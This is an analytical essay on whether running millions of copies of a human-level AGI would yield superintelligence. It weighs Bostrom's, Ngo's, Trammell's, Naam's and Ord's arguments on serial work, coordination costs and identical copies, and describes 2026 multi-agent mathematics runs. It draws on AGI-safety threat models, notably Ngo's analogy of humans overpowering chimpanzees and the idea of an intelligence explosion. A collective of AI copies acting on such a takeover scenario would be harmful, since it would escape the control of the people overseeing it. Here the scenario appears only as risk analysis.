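# Do many copies of a human-level AGI amount to superintelligence?

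## What superintelligence means, and the argument from cheap copying

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most kinds of cognitive work about as well as a human. Superintelligence means a system that does such work far better than humans. One proposed path from AGI to superintelligence is to run many copies of an AGI and have them work together. This would require no further invention, because an AI system is software and can be copied. Researchers disagree about whether a large enough group of copies would be a superintelligence or only a very large workforce.

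Some of that disagreement is about words. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the case for copying in 2020. In a later podcast interview with Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he defined AGI, deliberately loosely, as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks because it has the same general intelligence that humans have. He added that nobody yet understands in detail how general intelligence works, but he thought it fair, as a first approximation, to treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of. Size is similar, in that people readily say some machines are bigger than a person even though height, weight and width don't always increase together.

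Copying a narrow system, such as a chess program, only gets more of the same job done. A general system, as Ngo described it to Filan, can pick up a new task from a couple of demonstrations and act coherently over days, weeks or months, so its copies could fill different posts in one organisation.

### Bostrom's three forms

In chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for minds that far surpass today's most capable humans in many very general kinds of thinking. He divided them into three forms.

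A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a human brain simulated in software at ten thousand times its natural speed. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Bostrom counted firms, academic communities and even humankind as a whole among today's collective intelligences, so a collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform all of them. In his view, a 50 per cent rise in the world's population would fall far short of this. He gave the example of MegaEarth, an imagined planet that would qualify, with our present technology for communicating and coordinating but a million times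 our population. If one scientist of Einstein's calibre is born for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter qualitatively. Bostrom wrote that it would be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

Copying an AGI leads most directly to the collective form. Bostrom wrote that groups excel at problems with parts that different members can solve at the same time and check independently, such as designing the components of a spacecraft. A speed superintelligence has the advantage on tasks with many steps that each depend on the one before. Bostrom also suspected that some problems have so many interlocking parts that a loosely organised group of ordinary minds could never solve them, however large it was, unless it first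 made itself smarter. But he thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so a group without great depth of insight might still produce a mind that had it.

He also treats the boundary between a group and a single mind as a matter of degree. As the members of a group communicate and coordinate more closely, they may at some point become one unified intellect and, with enough integration, a quality superintelligence. This matters more for AI copies than for people, because copies can exchange memories and learned skills as data. On this view, whether a million copies are only a group depends on how closely they are integrated.

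In *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2014) doubted that the collective form belongs on the list. She compared intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Collective intelligence looked to her like a means of becoming faster or better, not a separate way of improving. She also suspected that a comparable speed intelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. Suppose the task is to find one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. She allowed an exception because groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies would benefit less from this than a group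 of humans, at least until the copies have had different experiences.

### Ngo's argument

Ngo set out the copying argument in the part on superintelligence of *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), his attempt at the most compelling case that AGI might threaten humanity's existence. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A copy of an AGI has all the skills and knowledge of the original.
2. Running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original did.
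3. AGIs can break a difficult task into easier subtasks, as humans do.
4. So a large group of copies can carry out significantly more complex tasks than the original could alone.

He called such a group a collective AGI. Because copying is so easy and useful, he thought the default expectation should be that people will deploy superintelligence as a collective AGI.

A copy of a human-level AGI would almost certainly keep the original's skills, as copies of every AI model in use already do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, adds that operators can copy an AI's memory state as well as its code, so a new copy starts with everything the original has experienced. A firm that wants a second human expert must hire or train one, but a firm that runs AI can train one copy as a specialist, start as many more as it needs and halt them when demand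 falls.

The argument depends much more on the claim about splitting tasks. Ngo himself observed that copying the AI systems of 2020 let people apply one system to many tasks without widening the range of tasks it could do. More copies add up to greater ability only if they can divide a problem that is too hard for any one of them into pieces they can solve, and then combine the answers. Some problems are hard to solve this way, and critics of the argument concentrate on those.

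The steps also stop short of what Ngo meant by superintelligence. The same part of *AGI safety from first principles* defines it as doing better than all of humanity could if it coordinated globally, without help from other advanced AI. A group can outperform one of its members without outperforming eight billion people. Ngo wrote only that copying "could give rise to" a superintelligence, and he named two other routes that would add to the effect of copying: cultural learning, in which AGIs acquire knowledge from one another, and recursive improvement, in which AGIs improve the training of their successors.

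Ngo anticipated the objection that members of a large group would get in each other's way. He answered that we should expect individual AGIs to surpass humans at the skills coordination depends on, such as using language and modelling what others think, for the same reasons we should expect them to surpass humans in general. Those reasons are that electronic components run far faster than neurons, that an artificial network can be much larger than a brain, and that evolution has had little time to select for the skills most useful in modern life.

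This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the case under discussion, because a system that beats humans at language and at reading other minds is already superhuman in the skills that matter most for teamwork. The answer therefore supports the claim that copies of a somewhat superhuman AGI would coordinate well more than it supports the same claim about copies of an AGI that only matches people. Bostrom's reply does apply to human-level AGI. He argued that much of the waste in human organisations comes from members who want different things, which a clan of identical programs with one shared goal would avoid. The copies would still have to decide who does what and avoid doing the same job twice.

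In an earlier essay, *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) conceded that one person with a brain twice the normal size would be far cleverer than two ordinary people working together. The parts of a single brain or neural network are optimised together, whereas separate agents have to pass messages. He repeated the point to Filan two years later, saying that one system trained as a whole should be more efficient than many systems trying to work together. But a group is more flexible because its members can redesign their own procedures, and he thought it much easier to improve how people or AIs coordinate than to improve how a brain works. The case for copies is therefore that additional copies cost little once a developer has paid for one AGI, not that a group is the best use of a given amount of computing power.

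### Humans and chimpanzees

*AGIs as collectives* also makes a comparison with chimpanzees that gives the argument much of its appeal. Ngo wrote that humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans went through cultural evolution, not because one human was clever enough to take over the world. Each generation kept and added to what earlier ones had learned, which made the human collective far more intelligent than any person in it. Humans with writing, tools and trade can decide whether a forest is cut down, even though a lone human in that forest is not obviously a match for a troop of chimpanzees.

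The history supports the claim that a collective of ordinary minds can reach a level of power that no member could approach. But culture multiplied an advantage that each human already had over other animals. Chimpanzees also live in groups, yet they never built a civilisation. Bostrom pointed out that ants in their large, orderly colonies, and even chimpanzees and dolphins that humans have trained intensively, lack most of the abilities that set humans apart. He credited those abilities to a considerable extent to specific features of the human brain.

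Human-level copies would be competing with humans, who already have cumulative culture and a very large population, so the copies could not win merely by having what chimpanzees lacked. They would need to be better at culture than people are. Ngo believed they could be. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he saw little reason to think that humans have reached the peak of the ability to learn from others, or that an AGI's advantage over humans in this ability could not be much larger than ours over chimpanzees. He may well be right, given how readily software exchanges data. But here too, the group would win partly because its members have an ability that people lack.

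### How many copies

Ngo argued that copies of an AGI would be cheap because training usually involves running many copies of a system at once, much faster than real work would require. The hardware that trained an AGI could therefore run a great many copies afterwards. He did not estimate how many.

Suppose a developer trains an AGI with 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic) over 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. Suppose also that one copy, working at the pace of a human, needs 10^14 operations per second. Write C for the total number of training operations, T for the training time in seconds and r for the operations per second that a copy needs. Then the number of copies N that the same chips can run when training ends is

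N = C / (T × r) = 10^27 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 10^14) ≈ 1.2 million.

Every input is an assumption, and r is the least certain. If a copy needs 10^15 operations per second, the number of copies falls to about 120,000; if it needs 10^13, the number rises to about 12 million. Doubling the training time to 200 days, with the same total number of operations, would halve the number of chips and therefore the number of copies. The calculation also assumes that the developer uses every chip to run copies, that memory does not run out, and that the chips are as efficient at running a model as at training one. In practice, memory access often slows chips when they run a model, which would lower the count.

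Even so, on these figures a developer that finishes training one AGI can start a workforce the size of a large city's population within days. Because the copies don't need sleep, 1.2 million of them running all 168 hours of the week would work as many hours as about 5 million people on a 40-hour week.

The number of copies would then grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year, through better hardware and more efficient algorithms. At that rate, the budget that pays for 1.2 million copies in one year would pay for nearly 5 million the next year and almost 20 million the year after. (Chips the developer already owns benefit only from the better algorithms, which Genewein and colleagues put at roughly a factor of three a year.) If investment in hardware also kept growing, they calculate, the number of copies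 operators could run would increase over ten years by a factor larger than the world's population. They caution that more advanced systems might need much more computing power to run, and that developers might use much of the new capacity for research instead of copies.

So the premise about cost looks sound for any AGI that resembles present systems. It is weaker for an AGI that reaches human level only by thinking at great length about each problem. That would raise r, and the first such systems might run as thousands of copies rather than millions.

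### What the group has to beat

Whether 1.2 million copies amount to a superintelligence depends heavily on what the word means, and on which human the "human-level" system resembles.

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete threshold. For them, a superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so on virtually every kind of task. It should also finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology and knowledge of 2010, because people with modern tools could in principle pass any test by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so a group of copies could qualify.

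Yet the same authors define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. For copying to be enough, it has to close the whole gap between one person of median ability and an entire research field.

Fifty thousand experts working for ten years supply 500,000 working years, and the 1.2 million copies supply about ten times that in a single year. If each copy is as good as a leading researcher, the group has more than enough labour, provided that adding workers can really compress ten years of research into one.

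If each copy is only as good as a median person, the copies work the same number of hours but are much less likely to amount to a superintelligence. A real city of a million people contains surgeons, structural engineers and a few first-rate mathematicians because people differ and have trained for different things, but a million copies of one median person include none of these specialists. The copies cannot easily make up for this by dividing the work, because dividing a hard problem well takes some understanding of it. People who cannot follow a proof in algebraic geometry would also struggle to list the lemmas it needs, however many of them worked together.

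Bostrom's standard gives a similar split. Adding 1.2 million median workers would increase the human population by less than 0.02%, and he thought even a 50% increase would fall far short of superintelligence. But 1.2 million copies of an Einstein would outnumber the 700,000 geniuses of MegaEarth, his example of a collective superintelligence. The copies would lack MegaEarth's vast supporting population and would all start with the same habits of thought, but the match is close enough to show that the answer depends heavily on who is copied.

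Ngo gave Filan a thought experiment with the same feature. In it, 10,000 of the world's best scientists and technologists have their thinking and their computers sped up a thousandfold, so that they get 500 years of work done in six months. Most readers will agree that the result would be extraordinary, even allowing, as Ngo did, that the scientists would find it harder to deal with the physical world. But the group is small by the standards of the calculation above, and the example is persuasive because of the scientists' talent and speed.

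However, the median person is probably too pessimistic a model of the first AGI. Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are superhuman in many respects and fall short mainly in generality. They list recent AI results that include a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. No median person could produce either. An AGI that had only just reached the median in its weakest skills would far exceed it in its strongest, and a million copies would share that uneven profile. The group might resemble a million leading researchers in mathematics and a million beginners in another field. If superintelligence must cover virtually all tasks, whether the group qualifies depends on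 its weakest fields.

The same paper suggests that a system at the level of a human expert across a broad range of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between the paper's two definitions, since no human is an expert in everything. Copies of that system would start from a much better position than copies of a median person because they would know enough to divide hard problems sensibly and check one another's answers. It would still be uncertain how much of its ability each copy could use when a million of them work on the same problem.

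## Limits on what adding copies can do

A million expert-level copies could fall short of a superintelligence for four reasons. Some steps of a task have to wait for other steps. Copies working together spend time and computing power keeping one another informed. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. And some ideas may be too big for any one copy to grasp, so adding more copies may not help. These limits need different remedies. Running every copy faster, for instance, shortens the waiting but doesn't correct shared mistakes.

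### Serial work

In 1967 the engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much a computer can gain from extra processors, and Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply his formula to teams of AI agents. Let p be the share of a task that workers can do at the same time, and N the number of workers. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

As the number of copies, N, grows, the time needed for the parallel share of the work, p/N, shrinks towards zero, but the time needed for the serial share, 1 − p, stays the same. If 95% of the work can be done in parallel, the speedup can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20 times.

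| Copies | 50% parallel | 95% parallel | 99.9% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 500 |
| 1.2 million | 2.0 | 20.0 | 999 |

If even a thousandth of the work has to be done in sequence, 1.2 million copies would finish it less than a thousand times as fast as one copy.

The percentage of a project's work that must be done in sequence can mislead, because a bigger project often has much more parallel work without a much longer chain of dependent steps. The longest chain limits how soon the project can finish. To meet Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence, a system must do ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts in perhaps one year. Suppose the longest chain fills all ten years. Copies that think at human speed but work 168 hours a week instead of 40 would need about 2.4 years to get through it, however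 many there were. They could meet the one-year target only if the chain would take the experts no more than 4.2 years.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks of this kind. It represents a task as a graph of steps, and an agent can start a step only once all the earlier steps it builds on are complete. When an agent has no more steps it can start, a coordinator starts a new agent on another step that is ready. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the work per step rises from 1 unit in the top layer to 10 in the bottom one. Chai fitted the pattern of links between steps to two real searches for better training methods, one for a language model and one for an image generator.

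These settings limit the speedup any team can achieve. A typical task takes roughly 3,050 units of work in total, and a single chain of steps from top to bottom takes 93.5. No team can finish in less time than the chain takes, so the speedup cannot exceed about 33. A team of 300 that never left a ready step waiting would reach a speedup of at least 29, before any time lost to coordination. The task has only 723 steps, so the thousandth agent would never have anything to do. The team could not stop early either, because in the two real searches the best recipe lay 94% and 92% of the way down.

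There are often too many possibilities for the copies to avoid the chain by trying everything at once. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that an AI model with ten trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test. The same exponential growth limits smaller attempts. If each step of a plan can turn out in two ways, preparing for every outcome of the next 20 steps takes about a million copies, and preparing for 30 steps takes about a billion.

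One standard reply is Gustafson's law of 1988. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how much human effort AI-assisted work still requires, describes the law as using extra workers to take on more problems in the same time, instead of solving a fixed problem faster. A million copies could run a million projects at once. That would make them a large and very valuable workforce, but Genewein and colleagues' test concerns a single problem.

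A better reply is that the copies could also think faster. Amdahl's formula compares N workers with one worker of the same kind, so it sets no limit on how fast each one thinks. If every copy thinks a hundred times faster than a human, a chain of pure reasoning takes a hundredth of the time. The group would then be partly a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, with a gain from speed that adding copies could not provide. Faster thinking helps less with experiments. Trammell notes that in training runs, many computations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten any of them.

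Better tools can also turn serial work into parallel work. Trammell imagines a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. But an accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. The share of a task that can be done in parallel can therefore grow, but someone has to invent the tools that raise it.

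### Communication

If any copy may need to talk to any other, N copies form N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten copies form 45 pairs, 1,000 form 499,500, and 1.2 million form about 720 billion. The software engineer Frederick Brooks used this growth to explain his rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

Human organisations deal with the problem through hierarchy. A group of 1,000 workers can be split into teams of ten, with a manager for each team, a manager for every ten managers, and so on up to one person at the top. This takes 111 managers and only 1,110 lines of reporting. But news from one worker may have to pass through five managers to reach another, and each manager passes on a summary. If every summary keeps 90% of what matters, 59% reaches the other worker. In a hierarchy of a million workers built the same way, the most distant workers have 11 managers between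 them, and only 31% gets through.

Information often goes missing because nobody thought to report it. *SquidAgent* (2026), which proposes a way to decide when AI agents should work in parallel, observes that models are good at listing the obvious dependencies between subtasks but overlook shared naming conventions, formatting choices and overall design decisions. A single agent would settle these as it worked. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes a related problem in programming. If closely linked files go to different agents, the agents must keep stopping to question one another or read one another's changes, and the job can take longer as the team grows.

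A central coordinator reduces this confusion, but Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that one slow agent can then delay all the others. Agents that choose their own tasks can work around a slow agent, but they send more messages and are more likely to overwrite each other's work.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term to Amdahl's formula that lowers the predicted speedup whenever coordination is not perfectly efficient. Each new agent costs as much as the last but contributes less, so beyond some number, adding another is not worth the money. Under this formula, unlike under Brooks's rule, an extra agent may waste money but never delays the project. The paper offers the result only as an order-of-magnitude guide.

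Genewein and colleagues reply that human hierarchies are deep largely because people exchange information slowly. Copies of one agent could share the same goals and send each other far more data, so an AGI chief executive might be able to communicate directly with every employee. Ngo similarly observed in *AGIs as collectives* that language carries much less information than thought, but AIs working together need not limit themselves to language. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that copies of one model should be able to understand anything the others write.

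Suppose each of 1.2 million copies sends the chief executive a one-page report every day, with about 500 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) per page. A human who spent two minutes on each page would need about 20 working years to read one day's reports. An AI would have to read about 7,000 tokens a second to keep up, which is plausible with enough hardware. But it would also have to notice when page 40 conflicts with page 900,000, and Mieczkowski and colleagues observe that a model can only consider a limited amount of text at once. The chief executive could split the reading among copies of itself, but each copy would know only its own share and would have to summarise it for the others.

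Some hierarchy would probably remain, but it would be much flatter. If each coordinator could deal directly with 1,000 copies instead of ten, a group of a million would need two levels of management instead of six. The most distant copies would have three managers between them, and 73% of the information sent from one to the other would arrive instead of 31%. This would be a large advantage over human organisations, even if the copies were no cleverer than people.

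Copies may also become better at dividing the work. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick (2026) reports that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". He says he was wrong to expect that people would need to design teams of agents carefully, much as they build a company. A good division of labour reduces how much the copies have to tell each other, though it can't make closely linked parts of a task independent.

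Trammell likewise expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together once AIs replace humans, because new copies don't need years of education. But he thinks there will still be a limit at any given time, and that raising it is a research problem. If the limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, it never holds them back. If it rises more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has good measurements to show which case applies.

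### Sameness

Adding copies can't solve a problem if every copy shares a blind spot that hides the answer. It can help if each attempt has even a small chance of success. If that chance is one in 10,000 and the attempts are independent, the probability that 10,000 attempts all fail is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds about 63% of the time. With a million attempts, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

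Real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose no copy can solve any of one half of all hard problems, and each attempt at a problem in the other half has a two-in-10,000 chance of success. A single attempt still succeeds once in 10,000 on average, so testing one copy at a time would not reveal that half the problems are out of reach. But 10,000 attempts at each problem would solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

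Trammell thinks the similarity between copies severely limits what adding them can do at present. Even if every instance of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, he writes, the instances would have much the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Duplication is also less useful in research than in manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing.

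A rare success is also useful only if someone can recognise it. Suppose 10,000 independent attempts are again expected to include one correct answer, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept about 100 wrong answers alongside the right one. For an accepted answer to be at least as likely to be right as wrong, the checker must accept no more than about one wrong answer in 10,000. Software that checks formal proofs can do far better than that, but for a business strategy or a theory of history, the only available checker may be another copy with the same blind spot. A related difficulty, which Genewein and colleagues treat as a possible bottleneck for AI progress, is that nobody yet knows how to produce reliable, general feedback quickly enough for systems that outperform humans.

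An obvious way to get more from identical copies is to make them different. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. They write that specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, because operators usually give one general model different instructions or let its instances sort themselves into roles. They leave open how much such differences can help a group of near-identical models achieve more together. Trammell is more hopeful about the long run, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains, and further training could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size.

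Training copies to specialize might take away some of the benefits of being identical. The LessWrong essay on compute overhang says that developers could apply any extra training to every copy. A reader objected that training a model for one task makes it slightly worse at others, so nobody could merge a million separately trained specialists into one model of the same size that kept all their skills. If the reader is right, specialized copies could still work together, but they would have to explain things to each other, as human specialists do.

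### Quality

It is less clear whether some ideas require a single mind to consider all their parts at once. Imagine a problem that involves 20 facts, and minds that can consider only 10 at a time. There are 184,756 possible sets of 10, so 184,756 copies could cover them all by taking one set each. But if solving the problem requires considering 11 of the facts together, none of the copies will solve it, however many there are.

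People get around limits on how much they can hold in mind by compressing what they know. Once someone has proved a theorem or named a concept, others can use it without thinking about all its parts. A group can keep building such concepts until a single member can grasp a problem that was once too big for any of them. This is probably the best answer to the worry that adding copies doesn't improve the quality of thought, and much in the history of science supports it. However, finding the right concepts may itself require a better mind.

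Ngo concedes that one doubled brain would beat two ordinary ones, which also suggests that adding copies has limits. He counters that groups are easier to reorganise. This assumes that groups solve problems partly through their norms, such as the rules of a debate, so better norms could make a group more capable while its members stay the same.

But the comparison with brains is weaker for AI. One reader replied to Ngo that many of the obstacles to modifying human brains don't apply to AIs. Developers already train larger networks when they want more capable ones, whereas nobody can double the size of a human brain. So a group of copies might be easier to improve than a person, but no easier to improve than a single larger AI.

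Genewein and colleagues accept that more computation works for some problems and fails for others. Their example is NP-hard search problems, which people usually tackle with clever shortcuts and approximations instead of brute force. Yet they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to a superintelligence. The AGIs in this scenario are faster as well as more numerous, so it doesn't establish that adding copies would be enough.

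Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible "abstraction barrier", meaning that AI trained mostly on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it were trained on just as much text, all of it limited to what people knew before Newton. They suggest that a large group of AIs might become a superintelligence even if this barrier kept each one at human level.

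That is possible, but copies trained on the same text would all face the same barrier, so the group would need a way to learn from the world that its members lacked. The thought experiment also sets a harsh standard, since no human went from pre-Newtonian physics to relativity alone. That took many people more than two centuries and a great many measurements. A fairer test would give a large group of copies laboratories and plenty of time, and nobody knows how that would turn out.

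### Naam's sceptical essay

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that additional agents can solve many problems sooner but are much less useful for raising intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. He compares these results with models that predict an intelligence explosion and finds that the models assume far larger gains, both for 100 agents and for a billion.

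Naam relies mainly on the limit from serial work, broadly meaning that some problems are hard to divide. He says better results would require breakthroughs in how well agents split up problems, which may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems themselves. He also doubts whether groups can produce conceptual breakthroughs, which is a concern about quality, but he leaves that question open. Shrinking gains could also come from poor communication or from copies repeating each other's ideas, which better organisation or more varied training might fix. The results he cites would look much the same whether the gains shrank for these reasons or because the work was hard to divide.

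In an earlier essay, Naam reported that OpenAI had used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. It is hard to tell why the two figures differ so much. Experiments may hold research back, with extra thinking doing little to speed them up. The company may also have been short of chips for experiments, or have used many of the tokens on other work. In addition, a count of experiments doesn't show whether they were better chosen.

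The extrapolation to a billion agents also deserves caution, since that is ten million times as many agents as in the 100-agent comparison. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. But Ngo's argument starts from AGI, and copies with more general ability might be able to divide problems that present agents cannot.

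## What large teams of AI agents have shown

By late 2026, AI companies had run teams of up to 10,000 agents, which gave researchers some evidence on how quickly the gains from extra agents shrink. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated this in "Swarm Scaling" (summarised and quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*). Ord compares a team with a single agent that works for longer. If N agents each write T tokens, the team does as well as one agent that writes N^λ × T tokens. The parallel exponent, λ, would be 1 if dividing the work caused no loss and 0 if extra agents added nothing. Economists use a similar parameter for human researchers and call the loss "stepping on toes".

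Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the members worked at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents did the work of two, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. More generally, Ord estimates that ten times as many agents do three to five times as much work, which puts λ between about 0.48 (10^λ = 3) and 0.70 (10^λ = 5).

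The table extends both figures to larger teams. The last column gives the total tokens a team would need to match one agent, as a multiple of what that agent would use.

| Agents | Worth, if ten agents do the work of 3 | Worth, if ten agents do the work of 5 | Total tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 to 3.3 times |
| 100 | 9 | 25 | 4 to 11 times |
| 1,000 | 27 | 125 | 8 to 37 times |
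| 10,000 | 81 | 625 | 16 to 123 times |
| 1.2 million | 800 | 18,000 | 70 to 1,500 times |

These losses are large, but they might not stop a group of copies from becoming a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at roughly what 50,000 human experts could do in ten years. If human experts hinder each other as much as agents do, 1.2 million expert-level copies working around the clock for a year would do two to four times that much.

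That calculation works only if the formula holds for teams far larger than four. The four-agent result fits Amdahl's law equally well if a third of the work is serial, in which case no team could be more than three times as fast as one agent. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, told the podcaster Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026) that "we don't have very good science" on teams of around 10,000 agents.

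Ord also concluded that his estimate removes one reason to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better AI systems at an ever faster rate. He had hoped to find a lower λ, because a growing population of AI researchers would then add less and an explosion would be less likely. Other reasons for doubt remain, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which Trammell discusses in an essay for Epoch AI.

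### The Navier–Stokes run

In September 2026, OpenAI used a team of about 10,000 agents to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

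The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. Patel estimates that a person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to produce that much. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have spent most of their effort on their own work. If Ord's formula holds for a team this large, one agent would have needed between ten months and six years to match the team's result.

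The agents had help from OpenAI's staff, who asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. In response, the staff moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The result came from a combination of a large team, human direction and an improving model, and nobody ran the experiment with any of these missing.

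The agents also started from a human idea. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relies heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force this required was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Overcoming that obstacle was a major achievement for the agents, but it doesn't show whether a team of them could have invented the strategy.

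Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on these problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleges, Scientific American reports, that word of their method reached OpenAI before it found the proof. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have been completing a plan that people had already chosen, which would make the agents' contribution smaller.

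### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, but nobody had translated the whole argument into a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of its agents did this in 11 days, using about six billion tokens. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. A researcher occasionally told them what to prioritise, but people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

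DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the team had done and duplicated each other's work. Prove2Me, the software that solved the problem, keeps a shared map of the proof that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Agents can use the map to find pieces that still need a proof. Each proof goes in its own file, so agents rarely have to edit the same one.

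This arrangement suits formal mathematics unusually well, because few other projects divide so cleanly into parts with exact definitions. Once the team has agreed on the exact wording of a statement, one agent can use it in a larger proof while another is still proving it. The main danger is that the statement may be false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

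Anthropic later repeated the task with 1,000 agents, which finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as before. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the team used a third as many tokens. This time no researcher directed the work. One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers, and the agents used a shared database instead of Prove2Me.

The larger number of agents can't explain the whole improvement, and something else must have made the work much more efficient. If the 11-day run used 50 agents, the larger team had 20 times as many. Under Ord's formula, a team that much larger would be four to eight times as fast, which is close to what happened. But it would also use 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens, and this one used far fewer.

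The 1,000 agents may have done better because they ran on a newer model, or because they received a great deal of help, including the statements of 59 milestones on the way to the theorem and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. To measure the gain from the extra agents alone, Anthropic would have to give a team of 50 the same model and the same help.

### Failures of coordination

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which teams did much worse. In one, between 10 and 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The researchers tried five Claude models and three ways of organising the team, including one with an agent as chief executive. All the games were bad, with confusing controls, and how the team was organised made little difference.

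The models differed in how their agents worked together. When an agent finishes a change to a program, it asks to merge that change into the shared version. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made 876 and 980 such requests but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its changes while its agents collaborated on the same files.

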